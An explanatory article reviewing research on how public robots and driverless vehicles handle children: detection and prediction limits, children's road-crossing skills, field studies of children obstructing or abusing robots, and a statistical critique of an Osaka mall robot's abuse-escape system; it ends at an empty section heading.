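# How robots and driverless vehicles can behave safely around children

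## Why are children a harder problem for robots than adults?

A public robot is a robot that works where people who never agreed to deal with it can approach it. Examples include robots that mop airport floors, robots that deliver restaurant meals along pavements, and driverless cars. Most people near a public robot are bystanders, who neither use it nor mean to interfere with it, and its makers have to get it past them without hurting anyone. Adults make this fairly easy because they do much of the avoiding themselves, but children often don't.

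Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two models of cleaning robot at a large European airport. In one clip, a mother and child are crossing a hall, with an unrelated couple close by, when a robot stops directly in their way. If it had kept going, it would probably have been clear by the time they arrived. Everyone halts. The robot doesn't move, and after a few seconds the couple go round it on one side and the mother and child on the other. Then the robot starts again, straight into the path the mother and child have just taken. The mother pulls on the child's hand until the child is almost running, and the robot turns slightly towards them, as if to cut them off.

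Nobody was hurt, and the child did nothing unusual. Brown and colleagues call this the "halting problem". Bystanders cannot tell whether a stopped robot is giving way or stuck, so they guess, and the robot's next move may contradict the guess. In this clip the mother quickly corrected for both herself and the child, but a child alone would have had to make that correction.

### The cycle of detecting, predicting, planning and acting

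A mobile robot repeats the same short cycle many times a second. Cameras or laser scanners measure the surroundings, and software identifies which shapes are people. Other software estimates where each person will be over the next few seconds, which engineers call trajectory prediction. The planner, the software that chooses the robot's next movement, rules out movements that would bring the robot too close to anyone's expected position and picks whichever of the rest best serves the task. The motors and brakes carry out that movement, and the sensors measure again. A wrong prediction therefore does little harm as long as there is time for another cycle before contact.

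Children leave a robot less of that time, first because they are harder to detect. A child fills less of a camera image than an adult at the same distance, and a row of bins that leaves an adult's head and shoulders in view can hide a five-year-old completely. Engineers call this occlusion, and it affects low robots more. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) followed delivery robots through two districts of Seoul. The robots stood about 72 or 73 centimetres tall, roughly the height of a child just learning to walk, and sensors at that height have no view over a parked car. Researchers can measure separately whether detection software also misses children in plain sight.

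Sudden changes of speed and direction make a person's movement hard to predict. The simplest method assumes that a person will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. If a child is walking at one metre a second, the method predicts that they will be two metres further on after two seconds. But if the child turns round after half a second and walks back at the same pace, they will end up one metre behind where they started, three metres from the predicted position. More elaborate methods do better by learning from records of how people usually move, but they have the same weakness when those records are mostly of adults.

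Children are also harder for robots to handle when they are with other people. Human walkers recognise a parent and child as a pair even when they are some distance apart, as Brown and colleagues note from older sociological work on walking, and they avoid cutting between people who are together. The airport robots did not. One drove into a café queue, and another planned a path between two travellers and their bags. Treating the space between a father and his daughter as a free lane is a worse mistake, because the daughter may well run to her father as the machine comes through. When children play in a group, each child's next move depends on what the others do, so a robot that predicts each child's movement separately may get all of them wrong at once.

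Children also pose a problem for the planner, which often relies on people to move. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin found that pedestrians consistently had to give way and that the robots rarely moved aside. The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request to let them pass. This works on commuters, but a small child may not understand the request, or may come closer because of the voice. The robots in the study also ran from nine to four on weekdays, when most schoolchildren are in class, so a good record in those hours is weak evidence of how they would perform on a Saturday afternoon, when more children are out.

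Stopping is usually the right action for a robot, but an abrupt stop can endanger people close behind it. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) filmed a delivery robot that braked so hard that its back wheels left the ground, although no one on the street could see an obstruction. A pedestrian walking behind it almost fell over it. The researchers saw many such stops and note the irony that the robot's routine for avoiding obstacles made it an obstacle. An adult who stumbles this way can throw out an arm and recover, but a six-year-old trotting a few inches behind the robot has less room to do so.

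### Children's judgement and self-control

Almost all the careful measurement of how children behave near moving machines comes from road-safety research on cars. This research applies only partly to slow robots, but it shows which abilities children lack, and some of the results are surprising.

O'Neal, Plumert and colleagues had children aged 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and a group of adults, each cross a single lane of a simulated road 20 times (University of Iowa, *New research shows perceptual judgment, motor skills not fully developed*, 2017). Virtual cars passed at 25 miles an hour, two to five seconds apart.

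| Age | Share of crossings in which a car struck the participant |
|---|---|
| 6 | 8% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 12 | 2% |
| 14 and over | none |

For the six-year-olds, that comes to between one and two collisions each. The children's trouble was largely that they could not time their first step precisely to the moment the last car had passed. Even the youngest crossed as quickly as adults, and most children did not choose much smaller gaps than adults did, although the younger ones judged gaps less consistently. The lane was about nine feet wide, which takes roughly two seconds to cross at an ordinary walk. A three-second gap therefore leaves one second to spare, and a child who sets off half a second late loses half of it. The twelve-year-olds still timed their steps worse than adults, but mostly made up for it by waiting for bigger gaps.

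When a child starts crossing late, the delay causes problems for a driverless car as well as for the child. An adult who intends to use a gap in traffic sets off at once, so an adult still at the kerb a second after the gap opens is probably letting it pass. Software trained on adults would presumably predict that a waiting child will stay put, just before the child steps out. Children also judge gaps on poorer evidence than adults do. According to earlier research summarised in *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information*, pedestrians aged 5 to 12 seem to rely more on a car's distance than on its speed, which would make a fast car that is still far away look safer than it is.

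In the Iowa experiment, this gap between children and adults closed at 14, while other work finds a change at around 11. In *Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations*, participants pressed a button to signal their crossing decisions. Those aged 5 to 10 pressed more often and for longer than older children and adults did, whereas those aged 11 to 15 did not differ from adults. The differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Research cited in *An Examination of Child Pedestrian Rule Compliance at Crosswalks around Parks* also found that children get better at telling safe crossing places from risky ones from about age 10 or 11. The two ages are probably compatible, because pressing a button doesn't require stepping off a kerb at the right instant, a skill that seems to mature last.

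*An Evaluation of Parent and Child Perceptions About Pediatric Pedestrian Safety Skills* (Morgan, Stager and colleagues, 2026) tested 497 children aged seven and eight on a virtual two-lane road. A crossing counted as unsafe if a car hit the child or came within a second of doing so. Boys crossed unsafely 14% of the time and girls 16%, a difference too small to be meaningful. (The paper's discussion section gives an average of 25%, which does not fit these results.) Children's confidence about crossing was not significantly related to how well they crossed. Parents' estimates were slightly better predictors, but the correlation was weak.

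Morgan and colleagues explain their finding by citing an older one that is more troubling for robots. Children aged seven to nine crossed more often and faster than older children, in a way that resembled experienced adults, but they attended to approaching vehicles and overlooked other hazards. A robot can judge only by visible behaviour, so if its software takes a brisk, direct walk as a sign that the walker has noticed the robot and allowed for it, it will be wrong about these children.

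Children sometimes run out because they fail to hold back an impulse, and sometimes because they misjudge the situation. The evidence for poor impulse control as a cause is mixed. *Developmental Influences on Children's Pedestrian Route Selection* found that, among 65 children aged five to nine, those with less inhibitory control (the capacity to hold back an impulse) chose riskier routes. Once the researchers accounted for age and sex, inhibitory control no longer predicted the choice. Measures of cognitive skill still predicted it, explaining 12% of the variation between children beyond the 37% explained by age and sex.

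Impulsiveness continues beyond primary school. *Effects of Safety Attitudes on Crossing Behaviours of Students Aged 10–18 Years* lists sudden acceleration across the road among the risky habits of adolescents, and cites many studies in which parents and peers affect how safely young people cross. A twelve-year-old may therefore cross differently with a parent than with friends. Even if a robot correctly estimates a child's height and age, it can't account for this difference unless it can also work out who the child is with.

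Practice helps a great deal. All but one of the children who stayed in Morgan and colleagues' training programme reached the adult standard within 25 half-hour visits, and the average was under eleven visits. Nobody runs such lessons for delivery robots, and it isn't clear what they would teach. Cheon and Shin watched adults touch the robots freely, fiddle with their antennas and open the food compartments of parked ones, and concluded that no social norms yet cover this behaviour. Children who copy these adults will handle the robots in the same way.

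### Injury, a failed task and a bad lesson

The most obvious harm is injury. A machine can hit a child, trap a hand or foot, or trip a child who is following it. The robot can also fail at its task, leaving a meal to go cold or a floor dirty, and if it gets stuck on a narrow pavement it blocks passers-by. Finally, the child may learn something from the encounter that makes the next one worse, which is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens.

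People learn from how robots behave. Dobrosovestnova and Weiss (2024), in *What we Learn on the Streets*, interviewed three people at Starship, a company that makes pavement delivery robots. When the robots first appeared, drivers and robots would both wait at a crossing for the other to go. Over time, drivers learned that the robot, programmed to err on the side of caution, would wait whatever they did, so they stopped giving way, even where the rules may have required it. The interviews include no comparable observation of children, but a child with a free afternoon has more chances than a busy adult to test how a robot reacts, and may enjoy doing so.

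Reducing one of these harms can increase the others. A robot that stops whenever a child comes near will seldom run into one, but it will make few deliveries on a street with a school. Children who test it will also learn that obstruction, meaning deliberately standing in a robot's way, works every time. They might then try it with a vehicle that is too fast or too heavy to stop, though this is conjecture. Injury is plainly the most serious of the three harms, but a designer who counts only injuries in the present encounter will approve behaviour that causes problems later.

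### What "unpredictable" means

The word "unpredictable" covers at least three situations when people apply it to children, and what helps in one can be useless in another.

Some of children's behaviour is, for practical purposes, random. A child chasing a ball towards a robot may swerve left or right, and even someone who had watched a thousand such chases could only estimate the odds. More data would improve the estimate but never make the child's path certain. The robot can keep the child safe whichever way they swerve by leaving more space or slowing down.

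Other behaviour is fairly regular but unfamiliar to the system. A game of tag has rules, so a parent watching can predict roughly who will run where, but software trained only on commuters has no examples of the game. Engineers call this mismatch between the data a system learned from and the situations it encounters distribution shift. Designers can be surprised too. When passers-by began to help stranded Starship robots, one of the company's staff told Dobrosovestnova and Weiss that it made sense afterwards, but that "I would not have guessed that this will happen." Designers learn from such surprises one case at a time, and the possible cases seem endless. Even with 42 years of combined experience of deploying robots in public, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) say in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that no amount of preparation covers every scenario.

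Some children step in front of a robot deliberately to see what it will do, as children did in an early field study when they discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors. The robot's response is part of what causes this behavior, so records of how children treated an earlier version become outdated once its makers change how it reacts. Extra caution can also make the problem worse, because a wider safety margin lets the child stop the robot from further away. Yet for the first second or so, the robot may be unable to distinguish this child from one who has stepped into its path by accident, because both make the same movement. The difference becomes apparent only when the child who is testing the robot comes back and does it again.

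## What do children do to robots in public, and why?

*How safe are service robots in urban environments?* (Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues, 2010) describes how people behaved around robots at a public demonstration in South Korea. Young people stood out for being extremely curious about the robots and, quite often, aggressive towards them. Salvini and colleagues called this aggression bullying, which they defined as any improper and violent behaviour intended to damage a robot or keep it from working. Their results were preliminary, and "young people" may include teenagers. But they thought bullying could seriously hold back the use of robots, and make them less safe, unless designers dealt with it early.

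Researchers now mostly use the term "robot abuse" instead, meaning persistent obstruction, insults or violence towards a robot. The term is a little unfortunate because it suggests that the robot is a victim. People can use it without believing that robots suffer, and when a child wrenches a robot's arm, the child is probably the one most at risk.

### A humanoid robot in an Osaka shopping mall

Many of the numbers on this subject come from a shopping mall in Osaka. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) counted 185 interactions there between a humanoid robot and the public, and judged 19 of them, about one in ten, to be abusive. They later used these observations to build a statistical model that let the robot leave before abuse began.

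Children were much more likely than adults to stop for the robot (35.48% against 4.21%). If 1,000 people walked past and 100 of them were children, about 35 children and 38 adults would stop. Children would then be a tenth of the passers-by but almost half of the people who engage with the robot, so a designer who relies on the mall's visitor statistics will badly underestimate how much of the robot's interaction is with children.

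Abusive episodes lasted 238 seconds on average, while other interactions averaged 40 seconds. If those averages cover all 185 interactions, abuse took up about 40% of the time people spent with the robot. An operator would probably care more about that lost time than about the number of abusive episodes, which was 19.

The abusive episodes also had more children present and fewer parents. This is probably partly because parents stop the abuse, but the length of the episodes could also explain the larger groups. More children can wander over in four minutes than in 40 seconds, so a long episode would gather a bigger group even if group size had no effect on how anyone behaved.

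In many cases children persistently got in the robot's way, some said bad things to it, and at times they attacked it, according to the abstract by Brščić and colleagues, reprinted in Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015). A companion study at the mall lists kicking, punching, beating, folding the robot's arms, and bending the joints of its arms and head. A couple of times a child hit it on the head with a bottle, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*.

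Counting these episodes takes judgement because the coders who sort them into categories cannot see what a child intends. A girl standing in front of a robot may be blocking it or just looking at it. The companion study, *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* by Nomura, Uratani and colleagues (2015), therefore defined abuse by behaviour. The child had to offend repeatedly, in words or actions, against the robot's role or its human-like character. Stepping in front of a moving robot once would not count, but doing it again each time the robot tries to go round would, because that interferes with the robot's role.

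Brščić and colleagues also describe children who obstruct the robot "persistently". If obstruction has to persist before it counts as abuse, abusive episodes are bound to be longer than others, and some of the gap between 238 and 40 seconds comes from how the researchers sorted the episodes.

Studies are also hard to compare because their definitions differ. If a boy kicks a robot hard once, hoping to break it, and then runs off, he has bullied it as Salvini and colleagues use the word. But it is doubtful that he has abused it in Nomura and colleagues' sense, because he did it only once.

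### What the children said

Over 13 days at the mall, Nomura and colleagues approached children who had subjected the robot to serious physical abuse and asked them why. They obtained valid interviews from 23 children, aged five to nine. Most said that they were curious about how the robot would react, or that they enjoyed what they were doing. Some mentioned pressure from other children.

According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% of the 23 children interviewed (17 children) described the robot as human-like, and only 13% (three children) as machine-like. This suggests that seeing the robot as a mere thing is not why children hit it. A human-like robot may be more interesting to torment because a child can expect it to respond as a person or an animal would, and the children said they were curious about its response.

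But Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had attacked the robot. If 74% of the children who walked past without attacking it would also have called it human-like, then seeing it that way is unrelated to hitting it. It is also unclear how much a five-year-old means by "human-like". The robot had a head and arms, so the word may only describe its shape.

About half of the children believed that the robot could perceive what they were doing to it. IEEE Spectrum goes further, reporting that half thought their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for the robot. These are different beliefs, since a child may think that an automatic door notices them without thinking that it minds. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to stop abuse by having the robot complain. Believing that they are hurting the robot is not enough to stop the children who already believe it and carry on, but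 it might stop those who so far believe only that the robot notices them.

"About half" is also a loose estimate because it comes from only 23 children. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share among children who attack the robot could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. The sample was not random, since it left out any child who ran away when an adult with a notebook approached.

Children who are asked why they kicked a robot may also choose answers that excuse them, such as "I wanted to see what it would do" or "the others were doing it". The admission that it was fun is more convincing because it reflects badly on the child. Curiosity is probably a real motive, since it also fits what researchers have seen elsewhere in children who were never asked to explain themselves, but it is perhaps not as large a motive as the interviews imply.

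### From approaching to kicking

*Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, Kanda and Tomita, 2023) examines how an episode of abuse develops, whereas interviews reach a child at the end of one. It follows nine children who had seriously abused a robot, from when they first met it to when they left. It uses the Trajectory Equifinality Model, a qualitative method that maps the different routes by which people arrive at the same outcome, to describe escalation in four stages: a child approaches the robot, abuses it mildly, then physically, and finally severely.

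For each stage, Yamada and colleagues identified at least one event that seemed to lead children into it. They call these events "social guides", and all five involve other people.

| Stage the child enters | What other people are doing |
|---|---|
| Approach | Other children are already present |
| Mild abuse | Another child is abusing the robot mildly |
| Physical abuse | Another child is abusing the robot physically |
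| Severe abuse | Another child acts together with this one |
| Severe abuse | Others encourage the child |

Nine children are enough to suggest a model but not to test it, particularly as all nine ended up kicking or punching the robot. The sample leaves out any child who teased the robot briefly and then left, so teasing may seem to lead to violence more often than it does.

Yamada and colleagues tested the model on far more children. They coded the behaviour of 522 children who came into the area during 12 hours of data, and checked whether the events linked to the first three stages correlated with entering those stages. For the last stage, they used 40 hours of data containing 363 children who had physically abused the robot, and looked at which of them went on to something more serious. All five events correlated with the behaviour that the model links them to.

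In the second sample, an average of about nine children an hour used physical force on a robot, so the violence in these studies was not the work of one or two unusual children. The rate on an ordinary afternoon may be different, depending on how typical the 40 hours were.

The correlations don't show that one child's kick causes the next child's kick, because other explanations would produce the same pattern. Yamada and colleagues describe their statistical results only as correlations, although their account of the nine children reads as if one kick caused the next.

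Children who visit a mall together are often friends or siblings, and rough children tend to have rough friends. Two such boys might both have kicked the robot even if they had met it separately. They could also both be responding to the same situation. If the robot gets stuck in a corner where no adult is watching, every child nearby has the same opportunity to kick it, and the second child who does may not have been influenced by the first.

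Differences in how long children stay near the robot can also create a correlation between seeing another child kick it and kicking it. Suppose that every child near the robot has a 5% chance of kicking it in any given minute, regardless of what the others do. Half of the children stay for one minute, half stay for four, and three other children are always around. A child who stays for one minute has a 5% chance of kicking the robot and a 14% chance of seeing someone else kick it. For a child who stays for four minutes, the chances are 19% and 46%. Across all the children, about 15% of those who saw another child kick the robot kicked it themselves, compared with about 10% of those who saw no one kick it. This difference appears even though no child influenced another, because the children who stayed longer had more time both to see a kick and to kick the robot themselves.

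Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing children who stayed equally long and checking that the other child acted first, but neither step accounts for friends being similar to begin with. An experiment could do so by having a child actor sometimes kick the robot and sometimes pat it, then comparing how the children who arrive next behave. An ethics committee might object to the kicking, but it would have less reason to object if the actor either treated the robot kindly or ignored it. That version would show whether a good example reduces abuse.

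Children probably influence one another. Some of those whom Nomura and colleagues interviewed said so, and encouragement from onlookers is hard to explain as coincidence. The size of the effect is unknown, but it matters for deciding how to protect the robot. If the first kick causes the later ones, preventing it protects the robot from the whole group. But if children kick because the robot is stuck and no adults are around, a guard who leads one child away will soon have to return for another.

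### Delivery robots on the pavement

Studies of other robots since then have mostly found milder behaviour. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, followed a trial of delivery robots in Pittsburgh that ran from June to December 2021. Each robot, made by Kiwibot, weighed about 15 kilograms and moved no faster than a brisk walk. A screen on its front showed eye-like shapes and a few polite phrases. The researchers watched the robots for 25 hours over 16 visits and saw many children touch them, stare at them and block their way. Adults also paused to look, but children were more likely to stay and forget where they had been going.

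In one encounter, a robot approached a mother with four children and stopped a foot or two away. She put down the child she was carrying, and all five circled the robot and bent over for a closer look. The smallest child asked why it had stopped. When one of the others reached out a hand, the mother said not to touch it because it wasn't theirs. She tried to move the children along, but they stayed for about another minute. When they left, the smallest turned round to watch it go.

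The family, including the mother, obstructed both the robot and other pedestrians, though nobody wanted to stop the robot. It had stopped by itself because people were close, which gave the children a motionless object to crowd around. Weinberg and colleagues point out that the robot did nothing to satisfy the children's curiosity or to guide them. Most children who approach a robot presumably go no further, so it would be a mistake to place these children at the first stage of the escalation model and expect kicking to follow.

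Another scene is harder to classify. Two boys walking with their father found a robot that had backed up against a wall. One said he thought it was stuck, and the other said he thought it was dead. They pushed and pulled it about two feet. When they saw a second robot coming, they ran over, stood right in front of it with their hands pressed against it, and asked whether it could hear and see them. Their father stood a little over a metre away. The encounter ended after a minute or two, when a Kiwibot employee came over to talk to the family.

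A coder who saw only the boys' movements could record rough handling followed by obstruction, while one who also heard them would be more likely to record an attempted rescue followed by a greeting. Weinberg and colleagues note that the boys could have damaged the robot or hurt themselves, which would be true whatever the boys intended. A robot needs to detect where the boys' hands are to set how fast it moves away. Their intentions matter more to someone deciding whether the robot should scold them.

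The same ambiguity arises with adults. Researchers recorded about 12 hours of video of Starship delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England, for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*. A window cleaner stopped work to let a robot past, told it to hurry up when it was slow, and gave it a little kick. This looks like abuse in a still photograph, but the video shows him making room for the robot and moving it along. The researchers also saw young children block a robot's path while excitedly inspecting it, and a passing pedestrian grab and pull a robot's antenna. But people in the street mostly gave the robots barely any attention.

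Cheon and Shin spent a week in each of two districts in Seoul, where children on their way home from school in the middle of the afternoon waved at delivery robots, and the adults with them suggested taking photographs. To avoid seeing only people's first reactions, the researchers had picked districts where the robots had been running for more than a year, so the waving, at least, seems to continue after the novelty wears off. Weinberg and colleagues cite a similar report from Aachen, Germany, where children who met a remote-controlled delivery robot were interested and wanted to know more about it.

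### Waste bins, floor cleaners and a robot in a church

In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) placed two wheeled waste bins in Astor Place, a busy square in New York. Hidden operators steered the bins with joysticks so that they seemed to move by themselves, a method researchers call Wizard-of-Oz. In ten hours the bins had 274 interactions, and the researchers interviewed 65 people or groups.

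In one clip, two girls, whose ages the paper does not give, are sitting at a table. One waves a bin over. The other says hello to it and keeps waving until her friend tells her that it won't wave back. She holds up a piece of rubbish, asks the bin whether she may throw it in, looks inside and hesitates. She drops it in after her friend teases her for being scared, and both girls thank the bin as it drives off. They are exploring what the robot will do as much as the children in Osaka were, but they do not harm it.

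In another clip, a girl sees one bin bump into the other and asks whether they are fighting. One operator was trying to push the other's bin free. A woman who had already used the bins then comes up, says aloud that this is a rubbish bin, and asks it whether she may put something in. She waits for it to roll closer, takes that as a yes, and thanks it. Bu and colleagues interpret this as a demonstration for the girl, though she and the woman never speak to each other directly. The escalation model implies that children learn how to treat a robot by watching other people with it. If so, they can presumably learn good manners this way too.

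Children touch stationary robots as well. Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025), in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, placed a talking robot head in a large British church for three days. Many children and adults touched its face and head, even though a plinth stood in the way, and one person tried to roll the head. Such pressure can damage the motors that turn it. The researchers took field notes but made no video, so they don't report how many children touched the robot. In the worst insult they recorded, one of a group of visitors, whose ages are not given, called the robot a whore after it ended a conversation that had wandered too far off the subject.

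People interacted differently with the airport cleaning robots that Brown and colleagues filmed. The child in the clip with the mother was only trying to get past. Cleaning staff and researchers with cameras accompanied the robots, and travellers had flights to catch, so a child who wanted to play with one would have had several adults watching and not much time.

### How far the Osaka findings apply elsewhere

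We can't tell from these studies whether the robot's shape explains the difference between Osaka and the other places. The Osaka robot had arms that children could bend and a head they could hit, whereas a delivery robot is a box. But the studies differ in almost everything else too, including country, year and definitions. Children in a mall may have an hour to fill while their parents shop, whereas children on a pavement are usually on their way somewhere with an adult. To isolate the effect of shape, someone would have to alternate two kinds of robot in the same place, and none of these studies did that.

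The three Japanese studies also support one another less than independent studies would, because Kanda co-wrote the observations, the interviews and the escalation model. Confirmation by a separate team using another robot would be stronger evidence. Salvini and colleagues' report of aggressive young people in South Korea is independent but much less detailed.

Recent studies found less abuse by children partly because of how they were conducted. The team in England deliberately avoided filming children, who appear in the videos only at a distance or in passing. In New York, the bins were out on working days for an hour and a half to two hours from about 2 p.m., when many children are still at school. The English team's choice was ethically sound, but both approaches limit what the studies can show about how children treat robots.

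Adults abuse robots too. In Astor Place, a man asked passers-by who was responsible for the bins and later pulled one of the bins over. The six-month Pittsburgh trial recorded 17 incidents involving outsiders. In seven of them people kicked a robot, and in three they flipped one over or threw it into a skip, but Weinberg and colleagues do not give anyone's age. Yamada and colleagues cite newspaper reports of drunken men arrested for attacking robots, one in Japan and one in California. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes a field experiment in which a small humanoid robot called Nao offered people free gifts. Several people stole from the robot or touched it aggressively, but nobody did this to the human who made the same offer. The paper notes that most earlier studies of abusive behaviour found it to be common among children, which may partly reflect where researchers have looked.

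The same experiment puts abuse in proportion, since 388 people ignored the robot and only 17 ignored the human. Kanda (2023), in *Moral interaction for social robots*, also writes that most users have received social robots well, though some bully them. This fits the Osaka figures, in which about nine in ten interactions were not abusive. Abuse still matters to designers, because a delivery robot that meets hundreds of people a day will before long meet a child who abuses it.

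Evidence from elsewhere supports some of the Osaka findings. Children in Pittsburgh also stopped for robots more readily than adults did, or at least stayed longer, and children blocked delivery robots' paths both there and in England. Designers can reasonably expect children in most places to behave this way around almost any robot that is new to them. They have much less reason to expect that one interaction in ten will turn abusive, or that abuse will last four minutes.

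The most helpful data would be how many children come within reach of a given robot in an hour, and how many of them block it, hit it or help it. Companies that run delivery robots are better placed to collect this than any university team, because their robots already carry cameras and are on the street every working day. The companies would have to settle how to record children without their parents' consent, the same problem that led the researchers in England to point their cameras elsewhere.

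## Can a robot foresee trouble with children and move away in time?

At first, the humanoid robot in the Osaka mall politely asked people in its way to step aside, and if they didn't, it moved off in the opposite direction, IEEE Spectrum reports. A child who found this funny could walk round and block it again.

Brščić and colleagues then built a system meant to act earlier, while the children near the robot are still just curious. It estimates how likely abuse is, simulates what would happen if the robot moved to other places, and sends it to one that looks safer.

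### Estimating the risk of abuse

The system uses three models of how children interact with the robot, which the team built from its observations in the mall. One estimates how long a child who has stopped at the robot will stay. The robot has no reason to move away if the child is about to leave, but if the child stays for several minutes, others have time to join in.

Another model gives the probability of abuse:

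P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.5935n + 0.003218t − 3.084)))

Here n is the number of other children (zero if the child is alone with the robot), and t is the number of seconds since the interaction began. The sum in the inner brackets can take any value, and the rest of the formula, called a logistic function, turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives 50%, and a negative sum gives less.

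Suppose a child has been with the robot for 30 seconds and three other children are present. The sum is 1.781 + 0.097 − 3.084 = −1.207, which gives a probability of 0.23. If only one other child is present but 200 seconds have passed, the sum is 0.594 + 0.644 − 3.084 = −1.847, and the probability is 0.136. The paper's third example gives 0.048 for two children after 30 seconds, but this seems to be a mistake, because the formula gives 0.048 for a lone child and 0.084 for two.

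Working out more cases shows how the two inputs compare.

| Children with the robot | After 30 seconds | After 2 minutes | After 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| 2 | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% | 25% |
| 4 | 23% | 29% | 37% |

One more child raises the odds of abuse by about 80%, as much as another three minutes of waiting does. The size of the group therefore matters far more than the waiting time during a typical encounter. This agrees with the later escalation study, in which the presence and behaviour of other children were associated with each step towards violence.

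The coefficients are less precise than they look, because the team observed only 19 abusive interactions. A common rule of thumb for a model like this is to have at least ten events per input, so 19 is about enough for two. The effect of time may also be partly due to counting only persistent obstruction as abuse.

The third model describes how much speed the robot loses when children are around it. A robot surrounded by children makes little progress with its job and takes longer to get out. This is a good reason for it to leave before a group forms, even if it sometimes moves away from children who would have done no harm.

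### Choosing where to go

To decide where to send the robot, the system feeds these models into a simulator of pedestrians walking through the mall. The planner tries about a dozen possible destinations, runs 50 simulations of the next 60 seconds for each, and compares the results. Each decision uses about ten hours of simulated time.

The planner repeats each simulation because the outcome depends heavily on chance. A child may follow the robot to a corner in one run and lose interest in the next. Even 50 runs leave some error in the estimated risk. If the planner simply counted the runs that ended in abuse, and the true risk at a destination were 20%, its estimate would typically be off by about six percentage points. It could then reliably tell a risk of 5% from one of 25%, but it would often put 15% and 20% in the wrong order. Averaging probabilities instead of counting outcomes would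 reduce the error.

The planner prefers to send the robot towards busy places or the child's parent. The system cannot recognise a parent's face, so it goes by height and treats people under about 1.4 metres as children. An adult may be nearby and do nothing. In Pittsburgh, a father stood little more than a metre away while his sons blocked a delivery robot. IEEE Spectrum therefore goes too far when it writes that moving towards a taller person "ensures" that an adult is there to intervene.

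The robot is too slow to outrun children. In the team's field test it averaged 321 millimetres a second with the system on, so it would cover about 19 metres in the simulated minute. A child strolling at one metre a second would cover three times that distance. The plan therefore works only if the children lose interest on the way or behave differently once they arrive.

A model can predict abuse well and still be a poor guide to preventing it. In Osaka, fewer parents were nearby during abusive interactions than during others. Parents may have prevented abuse in the other interactions, or children whose parents let them roam may be rougher to begin with. If the second explanation is right, driving up to a crowd of strangers won't make the children who follow the robot any less likely to abuse it. Neither observation nor the simulator can separate the two explanations, but a trial that compares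 the robot with and without the escape system can at least show whether leaving helps.

### Eight abusive cases in 80 minutes

Brščić and colleagues ran such a trial in the mall. There were seven abusive cases among 31 children (23%) without the escape system and one among 26 (4%) with it. The robot's mean speed rose from 261 to 321 millimetres a second.

The paper reports a chi-squared test with a p-value below .05, which means that if the system made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance less than one time in 20. But the chi-squared test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when the expected counts are small. If the system had made no difference, the eight cases would on average have split into 4.4 without it and 3.6 with it, and statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in each cell of the table. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation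 by counting every way the eight cases could have fallen, and it gives a p-value of about .06 on the same figures.

The difference between p-values of .04 and .06 is too small to separate a success from a failure. It matters more that if one more child had abused the robot while the system was running, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of about .16. A 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly zero to 36 percentage points, so the data are compatible with the system preventing almost no abuse or nearly all of it.

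Even this probably overstates the evidence, because both tests assume that each child acts independently. Children at a mall come in groups, and they copy and encourage one another. If the seven cases came from two groups of friends, the comparison depends on two rowdy groups turning up in one condition and not the other, which could easily happen by chance in 80 minutes.

The trial is encouraging evidence that leaving early can reduce abuse, but it doesn't show by how much. A much better test would have been practical. If the system really halves the rate of abuse, from 23% to about 11%, researchers would need about 170 children in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, assuming the children acted independently. The trial met 57 children in 80 minutes, so at the same rate this would take about eight hours. Because friends influence each other, the test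 would need to be longer, perhaps several days. Running it over several days would also show whether children who know the robot learn to chase it.

The rise in mean speed is hard to interpret. It shows that the robot moved more freely, but a robot that spent the whole afternoon running away from children would also do well on this measure. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024), a later paper by a group that includes two members of the original team, makes a similar point about the earlier work. It says that escaping reduced the number of abuse cases but still disrupted the robot's task. A detour matters little to a robot that only patrols. A robot delivering lunch loses time with every detour, and the busy place it heads for may be in the wrong direction.

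### What the mall's sensors supplied

The simulator needs the position of everyone, including people the robot can't see. In Osaka, sensors on the ceiling and walls supplied these positions. *Datasets from the ATC shopping center*, a web page from ATR, the Japanese research institute behind the tracking system, lists 49 three-dimensional range sensors covering about 900 square metres, or about one for every 18 square metres.

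The data contain each person's identity number, position, height, speed, direction of movement and facing direction at each instant. This is almost exactly the information the escape system requires. Height distinguishes children from adults, position shows how many children are near the robot, and the identity number allows the system to time how long each has been there. The sensors also show which parts of the mall are busy at that moment. A second collection, ATR's *Dataset* of people approaching a robot, contains paths recorded with the same system and separates people who clearly meant to interact with the robot from those with some other purpose.

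A delivery robot on a pavement has no ceiling sensors. It could still use the abuse formula, since its camera can count nearby children and time them, but it would make mistakes that ceiling sensors mostly avoid. If four children have been around the robot for 30 seconds and one is hidden behind another, the robot counts three and its estimate falls from 23% to 14%. Losing track of how long children have been there has a smaller effect. If two children have been there for 200 seconds and the software takes them for new arrivals after they pass behind a pillar, the estimate drops from 14% to 8%.

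Choosing a destination would be much harder for the robot, because the busy corner it should head for may be out of sight. The robot might instead use a stored map of how crowded each place usually is at each hour. Such a map would be easy to make. ATR's page lists 92 days of tracking data, mostly from Wednesdays and Sundays, which could be used to test how well the map predicts the crowd on a new day. The map would fail on unusual days, such as when a school holiday fills the mall with children at a normally quiet time.

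### Predicting contact from the robot's own camera

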